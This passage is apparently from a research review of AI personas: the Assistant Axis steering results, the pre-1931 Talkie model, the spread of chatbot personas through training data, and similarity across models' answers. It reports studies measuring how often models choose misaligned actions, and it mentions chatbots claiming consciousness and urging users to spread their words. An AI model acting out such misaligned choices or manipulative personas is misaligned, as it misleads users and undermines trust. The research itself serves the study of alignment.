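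This comparison is limited because both models processed the same text. The chat model had already generated the answers for characters such as a bard or a consultant, so the base model only had to represent the differences between them. The result shows that post-training barely changed how Gemma represents these characters when processing existing text, but not that the base model would have written them the same way or had any tendency to become the Assistant.

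Lu and colleagues also report that each role's vectors in the base and chat models had a cosine similarity above 0.99. If they compared the vectors before subtracting the average, this figure means little, because activations usually share a large component regardless of the text. Comparing the base model's pirate vector with the chat model's accountant vector would show how much of the similarity is specific to the role.

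Their steering experiment is more informative because the base models generated their own text. The team took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each combination of opening and steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant made spiritual answers rarer and supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, more common. Words such as "friendly" and "helpful" also appeared more often. The side effects differed between the models, with Gemma's completions describing a less outgoing and less anxious speaker and Llama's a less creative and curious one.

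Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. The experiment supports this for the direction they tested. However, that direction came from the chat models, so the experiment can't show whether helpful professionals stand out in an unsteered base model. The therapists are also a little odd, because therapy-like conversations moved the team's chat models away from the Assistant. Perhaps a counsellor's job is close to the Assistant but the intimate tone of such conversations is far from it.

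### A chat model from before 1931

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a "vintage" language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Most chat models are trained on a great deal of text about chatbots, but Talkie's training data contains almost none. If a persona also appears in Talkie, modern writing about AI is unlikely to be the reason.

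The control is only partial. Some later text got through the filters, so Talkie has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Post-training added more modern influence. Levine and colleagues began it with question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, to avoid teaching Talkie modern ideas of a chat assistant. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this influences its behaviour, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after reinforcement learning. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that no model was fully free of a shared LLM style. Some of that style in Talkie may have come from Claude.

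Breen's *Talkie Persona Library* adapts the *Neuron Persona Library*'s search of Qwen3-8B to Talkie. The first pass covered 400 random neurons, ten from each of 40 layers, which is fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons. Later passes focused on promising layers. The personas in the replies include a departed spirit, a water-hen, an Egyptian sin-cleanser, Rebellion personified and the Mayor of Vanity. The last may be partly based on *The Pilgrim's Progress*, in which Vanity is a town.

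These characters show that a model can answer as a ghost or an animal without training on modern writing about AI. But they can't establish that Talkie and Qwen share a set of favoured personas, because a separate AI judge picked the most prominent discoveries for surprise, specificity and readability, and the two libraries used different judges.

The models also identify themselves differently without a push. Qwen3-8B answers that it is Qwen, while Talkie's normal answers include historical people and professions. Talkie's lack of a settled AI identity is consistent with the idea that this identity comes from modern text or from post-training that teaches a model its name. Because Talkie gives such answers without a push, counting the personas in Breen's library doesn't measure the effect of the pushes.

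A cleaner comparison would be between Talkie and its "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues built with the same design but trained on web text. Researchers could give both models the same post-training and the same pushes, including random ones, and have one judge label all the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They could then repeat the test on several other historical models listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1913. Any persona type that was common in all of them would be hard to attribute to modern chatbots.

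### Do vivid personas spread through training data?

People post their conversations with chatbots online, others write about them, and developers train later models on this text. According to one argument, this favours characters that attract attention. People will copy the words of a chatbot that declares itself conscious and asks users to spread the word, while a chatbot that asks users to delete the conversation will leave almost no text to train on, even if it appears just as often. After a few generations of models, the first character could be common because people found it memorable and shared it.

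The usual examples are Nova, a name that several such characters have given themselves, and Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people have since elicited from Llama models. These examples show that a later model can imitate a famous chatbot, as it can imitate any famous person, but not that it would do so unprompted. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B also reportedly called itself Jabberwacky, a chatbot from the 1990s, more or less spontaneously, though Jabberwacky was not especially famous.

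The argument requires that text about AI characters change how a later model behaves, and that vivid characters benefit more from this than dull ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the first requirement by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios about AI systems.

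| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios related to the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI clearly affected the models, but the added villains had little effect. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may partly mean that the model's predictions of what an AI would do had become less certain. The villains had no effect on the other scenarios. After identical post-training, the model trained on text about them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Good examples had a more lasting effect. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved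 AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also held post-training fixed. Models that encountered the planted persona throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The two studies had different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents in the last 10% of base training, but in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, adding the persona only at the end did not improve the model's choices in moral dilemmas. The studies used different kinds of documents and different tests, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

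Neither study tests the second step, that vivid characters spread better. Researchers could test it by writing equal numbers of transcripts featuring a flamboyant chatbot and a dull one, adding both sets to the pretraining text, and seeing which character the new model adopts more readily. In a second version, they could let people choose which transcripts to share before training the next model. If the flamboyant character spread only in the second version, its advantage would come from people's choices about what to share rather than from anything in the model.

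There is some evidence that names spread between models. When the adversarial prompts in *STEMMA* (2026) got a model to name the wrong developer, it usually named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These models may have trained on answers from Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, but they could also have learned the names from ordinary web pages, which mention those companies often. A model that uses another's name also may not share its persona, since it can call itself Claude and behave quite unlike Claude.

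### Similar answers from different models

Different models often give similar answers even when many answers would do. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers to vectors and found that the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. They suggest shared training data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but couldn't confirm either because developers keep their training data secret.

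Part of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity. In one of the 2026 paper's tests, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time included a river, but neither team collected human answers, and people might well choose rivers too.

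Similar answers don't imply similar personas, because a librarian and a con artist could both compare time to a river. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that 18% of the named characters in English stories by 19 models were called Elara, compared with 0.7% for the most popular name in the American birth records it used. We can't tell from this shared habit whether the models are kind, boastful or cruel.

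Models can also share their most common answers and still be easy to tell apart. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies which of 94 models is responding, with 92.5% accuracy, from forty one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color". The models mostly agree, but each departs from the consensus in its own consistent way. Similarly, Ko and Geiping found that different models' conversations with themselves ended in different regions.

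Researchers could test whether answers of this kind reveal anything about persona by asking one model for a metaphor and a short story while it plays a villain, then a librarian, then the default Assistant. If the river metaphor and the name Elara appear every time, they are habits the model keeps in any role, and finding them in ten models would not be evidence of a shared persona. Advice about the neighbour's lost wallet would be a better basis for comparison, because the villain and the librarian should give different advice.
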